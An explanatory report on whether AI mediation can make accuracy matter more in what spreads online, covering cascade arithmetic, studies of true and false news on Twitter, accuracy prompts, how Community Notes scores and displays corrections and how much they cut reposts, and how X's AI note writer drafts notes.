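# Can AI mediation make accuracy matter more in which claims spread online?

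## What would it mean for accuracy to matter more in what spreads?

How far a claim spreads on social media, whether true or false, depends on the people who post and repost it, the software that ranks the feed, and any correction shown next to it. AI systems now draft corrections, answer users who ask whether a post is true, argue with people about false beliefs, and help to rank posts. AI mediation means any use of an AI system between a claim and its audience, whether the system annotates, answers, converses, summarises or ranks.

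A large language model is an AI system trained on text to write and converse. Assistants are public chatbots, such as Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, that are built on these models.

AI mediation helps if it strengthens the link between accuracy and spread, which is how much further a claim travels because it is true, with other features of the post held equal. Other features have to be held equal because a true report from an account with ten million followers will spread further than a false one from an account with fifty simply because it has a larger audience. The link can also be negative, if falsity, or something that tends to come with it such as surprise, carries a claim further. Since readers cannot see truth directly, accuracy can affect spread only through things they do see, such as how plausible the claim looks, who posted it, and whether a correction appears underneath.

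AI can act on the link at five points:

- what gets posted, for instance when authors expect someone to check their claims;
- what feeds show, since ranking software chooses which posts reach which people;
- what people believe, say after a conversation with an assistant;
- what people share, which often departs from what they believe;
- what correction appears beside a post, as with Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers propose and rate short corrections.

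Improving accuracy at one stage does not necessarily improve it at the next, so evidence that people's beliefs have become more accurate does not show that what spreads has too.

### How small differences in sharing grow

Suppose that each share of a claim reaches 100 people and that 0.8 percent of them reshare it when it is true. Each share then leads to 0.8 further shares on average. Those lead to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. Counting the original post, the average total is

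1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 shares.

If each share reaches 100 readers, a false claim that 0.9 percent of readers reshare gets an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 shares in total. Researchers call such a tree of reshares a cascade. This one is twice the size it would be if 0.8 percent of readers reshared the claim, a difference of one reader in a thousand. If a correction cuts the false claim's reshare rate by a third, to 0.6 percent, the average total falls by three quarters, to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 shares.

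Audience size affects the calculation in the same way. If a ranking system showed the true claim to 110 people per share instead of 100, each share would lead to 0.88 others, and the average cascade would grow from 5 shares to about 8.3.

The formula works only while each share leads, on average, to fewer than one further share. Above that threshold, a cascade keeps growing until it runs out of new people. The formula also assumes that audiences never overlap and that everyone is equally likely to reshare, which is not true of any real network. Still, the closer a claim is to the threshold, the more a small change in sharing affects its reach.

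### Discernment and general scepticism

Discernment is how much more people believe (or share) true claims than false ones. The invented figures below show why researchers prefer it to a count of false beliefs.

| | Believe true claims | Believe false claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any intervention | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| After a correction that works on false claims only | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
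| After a warning that makes people doubt everything | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| After people learn more true news | 75% | 40% | 35 points |

The warning made people believe less of everything without making them better at telling true from false. A study that measured only false beliefs would count the warning and the correction as equal successes, and the true news as a failure.

Scepticism also distorts comparisons of reach. Suppose readers in the cascade example become a quarter less willing to reshare anything. The true claim drops from 5 shares to 2.5 and the false one from 10 to about 3.1. The false claim used to get twice as many shares as the true one and now gets roughly a quarter more, although readers are no more discerning and the true claim has lost half its spread. It is safer to look at the sharing rates for true and false claims separately before comparing totals. Johan Ugander,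 a Stanford researcher who studies cascades, makes the same point in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, saying that the easy way to stop false news is to stop all news, which hardly anyone wants.

People can become better at judging accuracy and more trusting of journalism at the same time. UC Davis' *Mainstream News in Your Feed Sharpens Fact-Checking Skills* describes a two-week field experiment with 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany. Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues encouraged people to follow two mainstream news accounts. Those they encouraged became better at telling true stories from false ones, knew more about current events and trusted journalism more.

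### What happened on Twitter

The best-known measurement of how true and false claims spread predates today's assistants. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which some 3 million people tweeted fact-checked claims more than 4.5 million times. They took the verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, which agreed with one another 95 to 98 percent of the time. They found the cascades by collecting replies that linked to a fact-checking site and tracing each reply to the original tweet and its retweets.

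False claims did better on every measure. True cascades rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false ones routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Accounts that spread false claims had fewer followers and were less active on average, so their position in the network did not explain the difference. Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a falsehood than a truth, after controlling for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. Removing automated accounts did not change the main results.

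That 70 percent doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy on spread, because the model controlled for the poster's characteristics but not for other differences in content. False claims were more novel than true ones, relative to what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. An equally surprising true claim might have spread as far. The researchers said they could not show that novelty causes retweets.

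The differences they found in the shape of true and false cascades seem to come mostly from size, because a big cascade is nearly always deeper and broader than a small one. False cascades were deeper (longer chains of retweets) and broader (more people at one step of the chain), which suggested to many readers that falsehood moves through networks in its own way. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) used the same Twitter data but compared false cascades only with true cascades of equal size, and the differences in shape almost disappeared. The paper also applied the method to videos, images, news and petitions, and found differences that remained, so matching on size does not erase every contrast.

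False cascades were still larger in Juul and Ugander's reanalysis, but a higher rate of person-to-person transmission, like the 0.9 against 0.8 in the example above, was enough to explain the difference. As Ugander told Stanford Engineering, this means that demoting accounts with huge followings or flagging long chains would slow true and false news equally. For accuracy to matter more, something has to lower the transmission rate for false claims in particular.

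Size is also the more reliable measure. Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original poster, so they don't show who passed the post to whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that researchers have to make many assumptions to reconstruct these chains, and that the scope for error grows with the size of the cascade.

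### Who picks the claims

A more serious objection is that the sample comes from fact-checkers, who examine disputed claims. The philosopher Maarten Boudry observes that they never check the many mundane truths, such as the result of a French presidential election, that reach millions of people within minutes. Poynter (2018), the journalism institute, complained at the time that news coverage had presented a result about fact-checked claims as a contest between truth and lies.

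Vosoughi and colleagues had foreseen part of this. Three students checked a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had looked at, and false claims again spread further. This answers the worry that fact-checkers pick unusual falsehoods. It is a weaker answer to Boudry's point, because an algorithm built to detect rumours had chosen the second sample. The original data also complicate the finding, because a larger fraction of true rumours than of false ones had over 1,000 separate cascades. A true claim that thousands of people post independently can reach many readers without any one cascade growing large.

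The result reversed when other people chose the claims. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2022) covers 15,256 tweets that volunteers had assessed in Birdwatch, the pilot for Community Notes. Misleading tweets received about 37 percent fewer retweets than those that volunteers called not misleading, after adjustment for the author's followers and other features. Hardly any ordinary users could see the notes during the pilot, so the notes cannot have caused the gap. But volunteers labelled only 872 of the tweets as not misleading, and people probably do not bother to vouch for a tweet unless it is already prominent. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) reports the same pattern after the programme expanded. Neither sample represents everything people post, and whether misleading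 claims spread more or less than accurate ones seems to depend on who selects the claims.

Recent work has mostly found that a story's truth or falsehood makes less difference to its spread than earlier research suggested. An earlier study of only 17 rumours found that false ones kept resurfacing and true ones did not. *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2025) followed 123 stories through about 2 million tweets and counted how often each came back after its first peak. A model based on ambiguity, meaning verdicts such as "mixture" or "mostly false", was 6.6 times as likely as a model based on falsehood alone. The best model used both and still explained less than 7 percent of the variation, so truth value is only a small part of what makes a story return.

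Experiments can exclude influences that are present in Twitter data, such as feeds and automated accounts. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments, with 4,607 participants in total. People and large language models wrote messages that were meant to be true or meant to be false, and participants found the true ones more persuasive and were more likely to share them. Persuasion depended mainly on whether a message seemed true, while sharing depended mainly on positive emotion and social engagement. However, *Why Don’t People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) argues that people are wrong to believe that truth persuades better. The two results may be compatible, since a skilful lie can also seem true.

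If true claims are at no disadvantage in the laboratory, the feed may help explain why false ones spread more online. Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that humans, rather than bots, were the reason falsehood spread more than truth, but retweet counts depend on both people's willingness to reshare a post and how many people the platform showed it to. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reconstructs the ranking system that X published in 2023, which adds up predicted likes, retweets and replies using fixed weights. Among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0 percent of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4 percent for posts linking to high-credibility ones. Because the score is a sum, many quick reactions can make up for missing replies, and in the simulation this gave low-credibility posts extra exposure even without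 more total engagement. The simulation was calibrated on 2024 election posts and rated sources rather than individual claims, so it shows a way the feed could favour falsehood, but not how much of the historical gap the feed caused.

### Why people share claims they would not believe

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed about 1,000 Americans 36 actual headlines, half of them false. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would consider sharing it. Participants were 55.9 percentage points more likely to rate true headlines accurate than false ones, but only 5.9 points more likely to consider sharing them. When a headline suited their own party, they were 10.1 points more likely to rate it accurate and 19.3 points more likely to consider sharing it. One false headline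 was about over 500 members of a migrant caravan being arrested with suicide vests. Among Republicans, 15.7 percent rated it accurate and 51.1 percent would have considered sharing it.

So an assistant that corrects a belief may barely change what people share. Much depends on why the gap exists. People might be confused about what is true, they might care more about their side than about accuracy, or they might not be thinking about accuracy while they scroll. To estimate how much each explanation contributes, Pennycook and colleagues ran a further experiment with 710 people. A control group only said what they would share, while a treatment group judged the accuracy of each headline immediately before deciding whether to share it. The researchers attributed 51.2 percent of the control group's sharing of false headlines to inattention, 33.1 percent to confusion and 15.8 percent to a preference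 for sharing the headline even though it was false.

Inattention should be easy to correct. In two further experiments, participants in the treatment groups rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline before the sharing task. Their sharing discernment was 2.0 and 2.4 times that of the control groups, entirely because they shared fewer false headlines. These multiples are relative to a small base, judging by the 5.9 points.

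The team then tested the idea on Twitter. They sent a private message to 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy, and asked for an opinion on one headline. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources these users shared rose by 4.8 percent on days when they tweeted. The average went from 0.34 to about 0.36 on the study's scale, where Fox News scores 0.39 and the New York Times 0.93. The effect appeared in plain retweets but not in posts where users had added their own words, as one would expect if inattention is the cause.

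Later tests support a small effect. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) describes randomised trials of accuracy reminders on 33 million Facebook users and about 76,000 Twitter users. In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that warming people's feelings towards the opposing party did not improve discernment, while a reminder about accuracy improved it modestly. Researchers who had disagreed about whether prompts work on American conservatives jointly analysed 21 studies with 27,828 participants. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, they report that prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 models, though the size of the effect depended on party for the single-headline version of the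 prompt.

Critics accept that prompts can work but dispute why. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, fitted a model of sharing decisions to data on several interventions, including fact-checking. They found that all of these worked by making people think of their reputation and by making sharing take more effort, and that changes in how true the content seemed played a negligible role. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, emphasize habits that platforms build through rewards such as likes, and propose feedback based on trust instead.

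If Guriev and colleagues are right, AI mediation should do more through a correction that everyone can see under a post than through a private conversation that changes one reader's mind, because only the public correction puts a reputation at stake. If habit is the main cause, the effects of either may fade quickly while likes still reward the old behaviour.

The other posts in a feed may matter as well. *Fighting misinformation with truth* reports on an experiment with 10,000 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in which a nudge to think before sharing could outperform fact-checking. Users often failed to tell true news from false, which limits how much a prompt to care about accuracy can help. The interventions worked substantially better when people also saw uncontroversial news that they could recognise as true.

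### A few accounts do much of the false sharing

These averages hide a very uneven distribution. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) reviews earlier work by Grinberg and colleagues, who found that a concentrated minority of highly active users shared the fake election stories on Twitter during the 2016 US election. This is compatible with the finding of Vosoughi and colleagues that spreaders of falsehood were less active than spreaders of truth, because Vosoughi and colleagues compared everybody who joined a false or a true cascade, while the Grinberg finding concerns who accounts for most of the volume.

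Exposure is uneven too. According to *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), common misperceptions include the beliefs that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is high and that algorithms are largely responsible for this exposure.

When a few users share most of the false links, an intervention's effect depends heavily on whether it changes their behavior. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 10 heavy sharers post 80 false links each and the other 990 post 200 in total. A prompt that halves false sharing among the 990 removes 100 of the 1,000 false links, while the same effect among the 10 heavy sharers removes 400. An experiment on a representative sample would measure the effect on the 990 very precisely but might include no heavy sharers.

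Ordinary users still matter, because a heavy sharer's post reaches people beyond the sharer's own followers only if others pass it on. In simulations, Pennycook and colleagues found that when one person's sharing improves, so does what their followers see and share, so the total effect of an intervention can be much larger than its effect on the people who receive it. A correction beneath a heavy sharer's post can therefore reduce the post's spread without changing the sharer's mind, if it appears while readers are still deciding whether to pass the post on.

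## How does Community Notes choose corrections, and how much do they cut spread?

Twitter (now X) launched Community Notes as Birdwatch in January 2021, with 500 volunteers on the first day. It opened the program to users worldwide in December 2022. An updated version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) counts about 1.4 million people who had written or rated at least one note by June 2026.

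A note is usually a sentence or two with links to sources. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) reproduces one from January 2024. The commentator Jackson Hinkle had posted that Yemen's Houthis were seizing Israeli cargo ships. Contributors added that the Galaxy Leader was British-owned and Japanese-operated and flew the Bahamian flag, linking to the Guardian, Reuters and the Associated Press.

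### From request to display

A note goes through five steps before ordinary users see it.

1. A user who thinks a post is misleading can request a note on it.
2. A contributor proposes a note, with or without a request. Contributors need a verified phone number and a clean record on X, and they have to rate other people's notes well before they may write their own. Since July 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too.
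3. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Some come across it while using X and others find it through a notification or a feed of notes that need ratings.
4. X's software recalculates the scores of all notes about once an hour.
5. A note that scores high enough gets helpful status and, after a hold of 30 to 60 minutes, appears to everyone under the post. New ratings can still remove it until two weeks after its author wrote it, when X locks the status.

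Notes that don't score high enough stay hidden from ordinary users, mostly with the status "needs more ratings". All notes arguing that a post needs no correction also stay hidden. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a November 2024 interview, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built the system, say that X's staff cannot promote or demote an individual note. If a bad note gets through, the staff change the scoring for all notes or switch the whole system off.

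### Why one side's approval is not enough

The first version of Birdwatch gave a note helpful status if 84 percent of its ratings were favourable. That kind of rule lets whichever political side has more volunteers approve its own notes. The team replaced it with bridging, which selects content rated well by people who usually disagree with each other.

The scoring model tries to predict every rating that every contributor has given, with "helpful" counting as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

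predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the global mean, which reflects how favourably people rate notes in general. The rater intercept i_u is higher for more lenient raters. The rater factor f_u and the note factor f_n place the rater and the note on the same line between two opposite viewpoints. When both factors have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes the note intercept i_n as the helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains.

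The software finds the values that best fit the whole record of ratings, which puts people who keep disagreeing about notes at opposite ends of the line. Nobody labels raters as left or right, but the line usually corresponds to political orientation, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes team.

Selvam and colleagues also picture a single note's score as the best-fitting line through a plot of each rating against the rater's factor. The line's slope is the note factor, and its height at zero, where a neutral rater would be, is the note intercept. If one camp loves the note and the other hates it, the line is steep but not especially high at zero. It can be both high at zero and nearly flat only if both camps approve.

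In an invented example, one camp of raters has a factor of −0.5 and the other has a factor of +0.5. For every rater, μ and the rater intercept add up to 0.3. Note A gets 90 ratings from the first camp, all "helpful", and 10 from the second, all "not helpful". Note B gets 50 ratings from each camp, half of them "helpful" and half "somewhat helpful".

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 0.90 | 0.75 |
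| First camp's average, minus 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Second camp's average, minus 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Note intercept (height of the line at zero) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Note factor (slope of the line) | −1.0 | 0 |

To get helpful status, a note currently needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A meets neither requirement, although 90 percent of its raters found it helpful and the old rule would have approved it. Note B meets both, although nobody was very enthusiastic about it. Another thousand helpful ratings from the first camp would hardly change Note A's score, because the line would still run through nearly the same two averages.

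The real calculation also pulls every score towards zero until a note has plenty of ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that this is like starting each note with about nine ratings that add nothing to its score. With k real ratings, note B's intercept is therefore about 0.45 × k/(k + 9). This gives 0.41 with 100 ratings and 0.38 with 50, and the note could not appear until it had 72 ratings.

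Among other conditions, a note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) lists additional scoring models for particular topics and groups of users, and since November 2025 X has run another scorer that can publish notes with fewer ratings. All of these models place viewpoints on a single line, so they may not detect a dispute that divides people in an unusual way. X's team is wary of adding dimensions because the software might then start to bridge differences in taste, such as whether people like jokes in notes.

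The formula does not measure whether a note is true. Jay Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, argues that people who usually disagree tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate. There is some support for this in a study cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, in which medical professionals judged 97 percent of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate, though medicine has an unusually large body of evidence to check against. But results were more mixed in *The trust-consensus paradox*, a 2025 review by de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. They found that 64 percent of the 50 notes with the most helpful ratings cited a broad range of reliable references. Elsewhere in the data, they found dozens of links to Kremlin-affiliated sites in notes with helpful status.

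### What happens to a post after a note appears

X does not demote posts that carry a note, so any fall in sharing must start with readers' choices. If readers share a post less, a ranking system that favors posts with more expected reposts could then show it to fewer people. Researchers have measured the fall in several ways, all of which depend on estimating how a post would have spread without its note.

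Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied 40,078 posts using synthetic control. They compared each noted post with a weighted mix of posts without a visible note, whose combined engagement had matched the noted post's until the note appeared. After that, noted posts received about 46 percent fewer reposts than their comparisons, as well as fewer likes, replies and views. The reduction over a post's whole lifetime was much smaller.

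Renault and colleagues compared 575 posts whose notes scored just above the display threshold, between 0.40 and 0.43, with 711 posts whose notes scored between 0.37 and 0.40 and stayed hidden. Notes with such similar scores should be of similar quality. Retweets fell by 49 percent once a note was visible. As a check, the researchers matched 1,700 noted posts with others that had gathered retweets at almost the same pace before the note appeared. The noted posts then averaged 594 more retweets, compared with the 1,250 expected from their matches, a reduction of 52 percent. Counting retweets from before the note appeared, total spread fell by only 16 to 21 percent.

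The largest study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), covers 237,180 cascades from October 2022 to June 2024, with a total of 431 million reposts. Its co-authors include Renault and both of Renault's collaborators. For each post with a visible note, the researchers looked for a post without one that was similar in topic, tone and the author's following. They then compared how reposting changed in the two groups when the note appeared (a difference-in-differences design). Noted posts lost 61.2 percent of their reposts after the note appeared, but only 14.9 percent of their total reposts over 36 hours.

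Estimates of the drop in sharing after a note appears thus range from 46 to 61 percent, probably in large part because the studies used different methods. Renault and colleagues looked only at notes that had barely passed, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes with higher scores reduce sharing more. Chuai and colleagues also found that the reduction grew from 36 percent in the first hour to 67 percent in the twelfth, so an average over a longer period is higher. The reduction would grow even if readers' reaction to the note stayed the same, because each lost repost also prevents later ones. Notes also seem to have become more effective since 2021, when visible notes cut retweets by only 25 to 34 percent in an internal randomised test at Twitter.

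The notes may not have caused all of the drop. A news organisation may debunk a claim at about the time its note appears, and matching posts on topic and followers cannot rule this out. The comparison around the threshold is less vulnerable to this problem, because posts on both sides had attracted a correction that many people found helpful. In that comparison, sharing still fell by about half.

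Notes worked equally well whether users leaned left or right and whether they encountered misinformation often or seldom. They worked less well on political and health posts and on posts from accounts with many followers. Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut spread by 68 percent among people who had never interacted with the author and by 59 percent among those who had. This difference may be related to Slaughter and colleagues' finding that noted posts take different paths through the network.

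### From one post to all misleading posts

The 14.9 percent from Chuai and colleagues is an average over posts that did receive a visible note. To estimate the effect on all misleading posts, one also has to count those that never got one:

total reduction = coverage × share of reposts still to come × reduction after display

Coverage here is the share of misleading posts that ever receive a visible correction, with each post weighted by the reposts it would otherwise get. Suppose misleading posts would get 100,000 reposts in total without notes, and posts accounting for 15 percent of these, or 15,000, eventually receive a note. If 30 percent of those 15,000 are still to come when the notes appear, the notes can affect 4,500 reposts. If the notes halve sharing from then on, they prevent 2,250 reposts, or about 2 percent of the total (0.15 × 0.3 × 0.5).

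These inputs are illustrative, but the studies suggest they are roughly right. A reduction in reposts of 61.2 percent after a note is displayed and 14.9 percent overall implies that about 24 percent of reposts were still to come when the note appeared. Multiplying the 14.9 percent by a coverage of 0.15 gives a reduction of 2.2 percent.

| | Coverage | Still to come | Reduction after display | Total reduction |
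|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15% | 30% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Notes that stop all further sharing | 15% | 30% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Twice the coverage | 30% | 30% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Much earlier notes | 15% | 90% | 50% | 6.8% |
| Twice the coverage and much earlier notes | 30% | 90% | 50% | 13.5% |

At the baseline's coverage and delay, notes would cut spread by less than 5 percent even if nobody reposted a claim after it received a note. Better wording therefore has limited value unless notes also appear sooner or on more claims.

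The formula leaves out two things that would make the true effect larger. Authors delete noted posts more often, which ends their spread, and a note about an image can appear on every copy of it. But the studies track posts rather than claims. Someone who would have reposted a noted post may instead share the same claim from a post without a note, in which case the claim's spread falls less than the post's.

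### Delay

Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post's publication and the appearance of its note. Noted posts received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours, and only 13.5 percent of helpful notes appeared before that point. Renault and colleagues found a similar median delay of 14.3 hours for 2023, and de la Fuente and colleagues found 15.6 hours for the year to March 2025. The average delay can be far longer than the median, at 62.9 hours in Chuai and colleagues' data, because some notes appear days late.

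Baxter and Keith Coleman, the X vice president in charge of the system, object to some of these comparisons. When critics cited a half-life of 79 minutes for a post's views, Baxter replied that this describes ordinary posts, and that the viral ones that attract notes circulate for much longer. The later figure of six hours partly supports him, but it is still only a third of the median delay. The designers have a stronger point about images. Once a note on an old or fake video is rated helpful, it appears within minutes on new posts that use the same video, and statistics that count each note once miss these cases. X also notifies people who engaged with a post before its note appeared, which may correct their beliefs but cannot undo their reposts.

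Coleman compares Community Notes with professional fact-checking, which often takes days. In the first days of the 2023 war between Israel and Hamas, the median note took about five hours by Coleman's recollection, while some fact-checks of the same claims came out two to four days later. In a simulation by Chuai and colleagues, notes that appeared two hours after a post was published cut its total reposts by 52.3 percent, compared with the actual 14.9 percent. With notes on 15 percent of misleading posts, that would cut reposts across all misleading posts by about 8 percent.

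### Most notes never appear

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4 percent of the notes written since January 2024 had helpful status, while 87.1 percent still needed more ratings. The share with helpful status has been falling since May 2024. In response to this criticism, Baxter says that many proposed notes are inaccurate or badly written, and that people like the system because its standard is high.

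That explains only some of the hidden notes. Others stay hidden because too few people rate them, not because raters disagree. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had met every condition of X's main scoring model except the 0.40 score. About a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Many will never get them, since 44 percent of the older notes in this group received no usable rating after their first day.

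Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are stronger, on eight separate measures, than those of at least five notes that X has already published. In past data, adding this rule to the existing system would have increased the number of published notes by 39 percent. Raters that X picked at random liked the additional notes about as much as those that only X's system had published, but less than X's published notes as a whole. When both systems published a note, the proposed rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours, so it would increase coverage more than it would reduce delay.

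Many misleading posts never attract a proposed note, so the share of proposed notes that appear doesn't measure coverage, the share of misleading posts that get a visible note. To measure coverage, De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which had over 111 million views in total. Only five carried a visible note, with a median delay of 46 hours. Half of the rest had at least one proposed note that never reached helpful status. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20 percent of 50 popular posts with false claims about the gunman's identity received a note. These small samples from chaotic events suggest that coverage is roughly 10 to 20 percent for misleading posts that reach millions.

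### Divisive topics

Bridging makes the most disputed claims the hardest to correct. De la Fuente and colleagues examined the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US elections that drew the most votes. They judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had displayed two. The posts that stayed uncorrected included false claims that the 2020 election was stolen. About half of the displayed notes in their wider sample covered soft news such as entertainment and lifestyle.

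Coleman says that the vast majority of the notes people see concern controversial political topics. Both statements could be true, because a few notes on political posts with huge audiences may get more views than thousands of notes on celebrity gossip. The designers also defend the gaps, arguing that a correct note that one side rejects would inform few people and that the system might lose the trust that makes its other notes work. Baxter adds that opponents can often agree on narrow facts even in a bitter dispute, such as that a video shows a bombing from two years earlier.

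The spread studies can't settle whether X should display more contested notes, because they show that people on both sides respond to notes only in cases where both sides had already approved the note. Like the designers, De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that wider coverage of contested claims would erode trust. If so, bridging alone can raise coverage only so far, and political falsehoods will remain among the least corrected.

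### Organised voting

Because a note needs support from both camps, each camp also has something close to a veto. In the example above, if the second camp's average rating of note B dropped from 0.75 to 0.55, the note's intercept would fall from 0.45 to 0.35 and it would no longer be shown, even though the first camp's ratings had stayed the same.

People with large followings have tried to get notes removed by asking their followers to vote against them. An influencer with more than 100,000 followers did this after a note appeared on their post claiming that Hurricane Milton was manufactured. De la Fuente and colleagues found a surge of "not helpful" ratings within an hour, and the note then disappeared. Hinkle made similar appeals 24 times in 2024, and half of those posts no longer have a visible note, though it is hard to prove that the appeals were the reason. Columbia Journalism Review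 describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had gained helpful status in about three hours and lost it roughly a day later.

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, that a coordinated group gets a poor note approved. A rater's place on the line depends only on past ratings, so members of a group can rate in ways that make them look like opponents. Their agreement then counts as bridging. In simulations with X's historical data, small groups could push some weaker notes over the threshold. The simulations covered only the core model, without safeguards such as checks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike.

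In response, X added another safeguard. It now recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. This makes it harder to promote a bad note but does not restore a good one that a campaign has voted down. Laprevotte's simulations also suggest that suppressing good notes is easier than promoting bad ones under the current rules, and that the proposed new rule would make suppression harder but promotion easier. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that some defences delay good notes, which would leave a smaller share of reposts still to come when the notes appear.

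De la Fuente and colleagues found no strong evidence that foreign influence operations had manipulated the ratings successfully.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and adopt a system modelled on X's. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, the feature now covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok introduced Footnotes in 2025 to supplement its professional fact-checking, and about 80,000 users had qualified as contributors at launch. YouTube had announced its own pilot in June 2024.

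These programmes have produced few results. In September 2025 a Meta executive said that contributors had written more than 15,000 notes and that Meta had published 6 percent of them, as de la Fuente and colleagues told Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. That is about 900 notes across three platforms, whereas X published 91,670 in roughly the ten months to August 2026. Laprevotte reports that the board's March 2026 review found Meta's system too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend to more countries.

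X gives the public access to its notes and ratings, but Meta and TikTok do not, so outsiders cannot repeat the spread studies on those two platforms. All the estimates of how far notes reduce sharing come from X. The move away from professional fact-checkers could also weaken the notes, because volunteers often rely on fact-checkers' work. A study by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, cited by de la Fuente and colleagues, found that notes linking to a fact-checker appear 90 minutes earlier on average than other notes.

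## Does letting AI write the notes make correction faster and wider?

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes in September 2025. An AI note writer is an automated account that proposes notes, and outside developers can run one if it passes X's checks. Only human volunteers can rate notes, and the bridging algorithm scores an AI's note the same way as a person's.

AI speeds up only the writing of notes. Someone on X still has to question a post before an AI writer sees it, and volunteers still have to rate the note afterward.

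### How X's own AI writer works

X runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, through several accounts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked in June 2026. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok models. They are therefore evaluating their own system, though they have published its code.

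1. **Choosing posts.** X sorts questioned posts into four feeds. The smallest contains about 430 posts a day, and several users have formally requested a note on each of them. The largest contains about 24,000 posts a day and needs only one indirect sign of doubt, such as a reply asking Grok whether the post is true. A model then predicts which posts will end up with a helpful note, and the system drops 83 percent of the largest feed.
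2. **Drafting.** Two models research each remaining post by searching the web and X, and can examine images and video. One is Grok 4.20. The other, CN Grok, is a Grok model that X trained further on Community Notes data. Each produces up to three drafts, or none if the post needs no correction or good sources are lacking. Another model picks the best draft from each.
3. **Filtering.** One filter predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful. Another compares it with the Community Writer's 100 latest helpful notes and 100 latest failures. A third examines screenshots of the post and of the cited pages, so a draft that calls a video old needs a source showing the same video.
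4. **Deleting.** Once a note is up for rating, software checks its ratings every minute. It can delete the note after as few as three ratings if volunteers seem unlikely to approve it.
5. **Trying again.** If a note has not reached helpful status after one hour, and again after three, the system may draft a better one. By then users may have suggested new sources.

In June the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts, submitted about 40,000 of them and got about 3,600 to helpful status.

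X also limits how many notes an AI account can submit. A new account has to submit 50 trial notes that pass automated tests, one of which requires working links in at least 95 percent of them. After that, the daily limit depends mainly on the account's hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted

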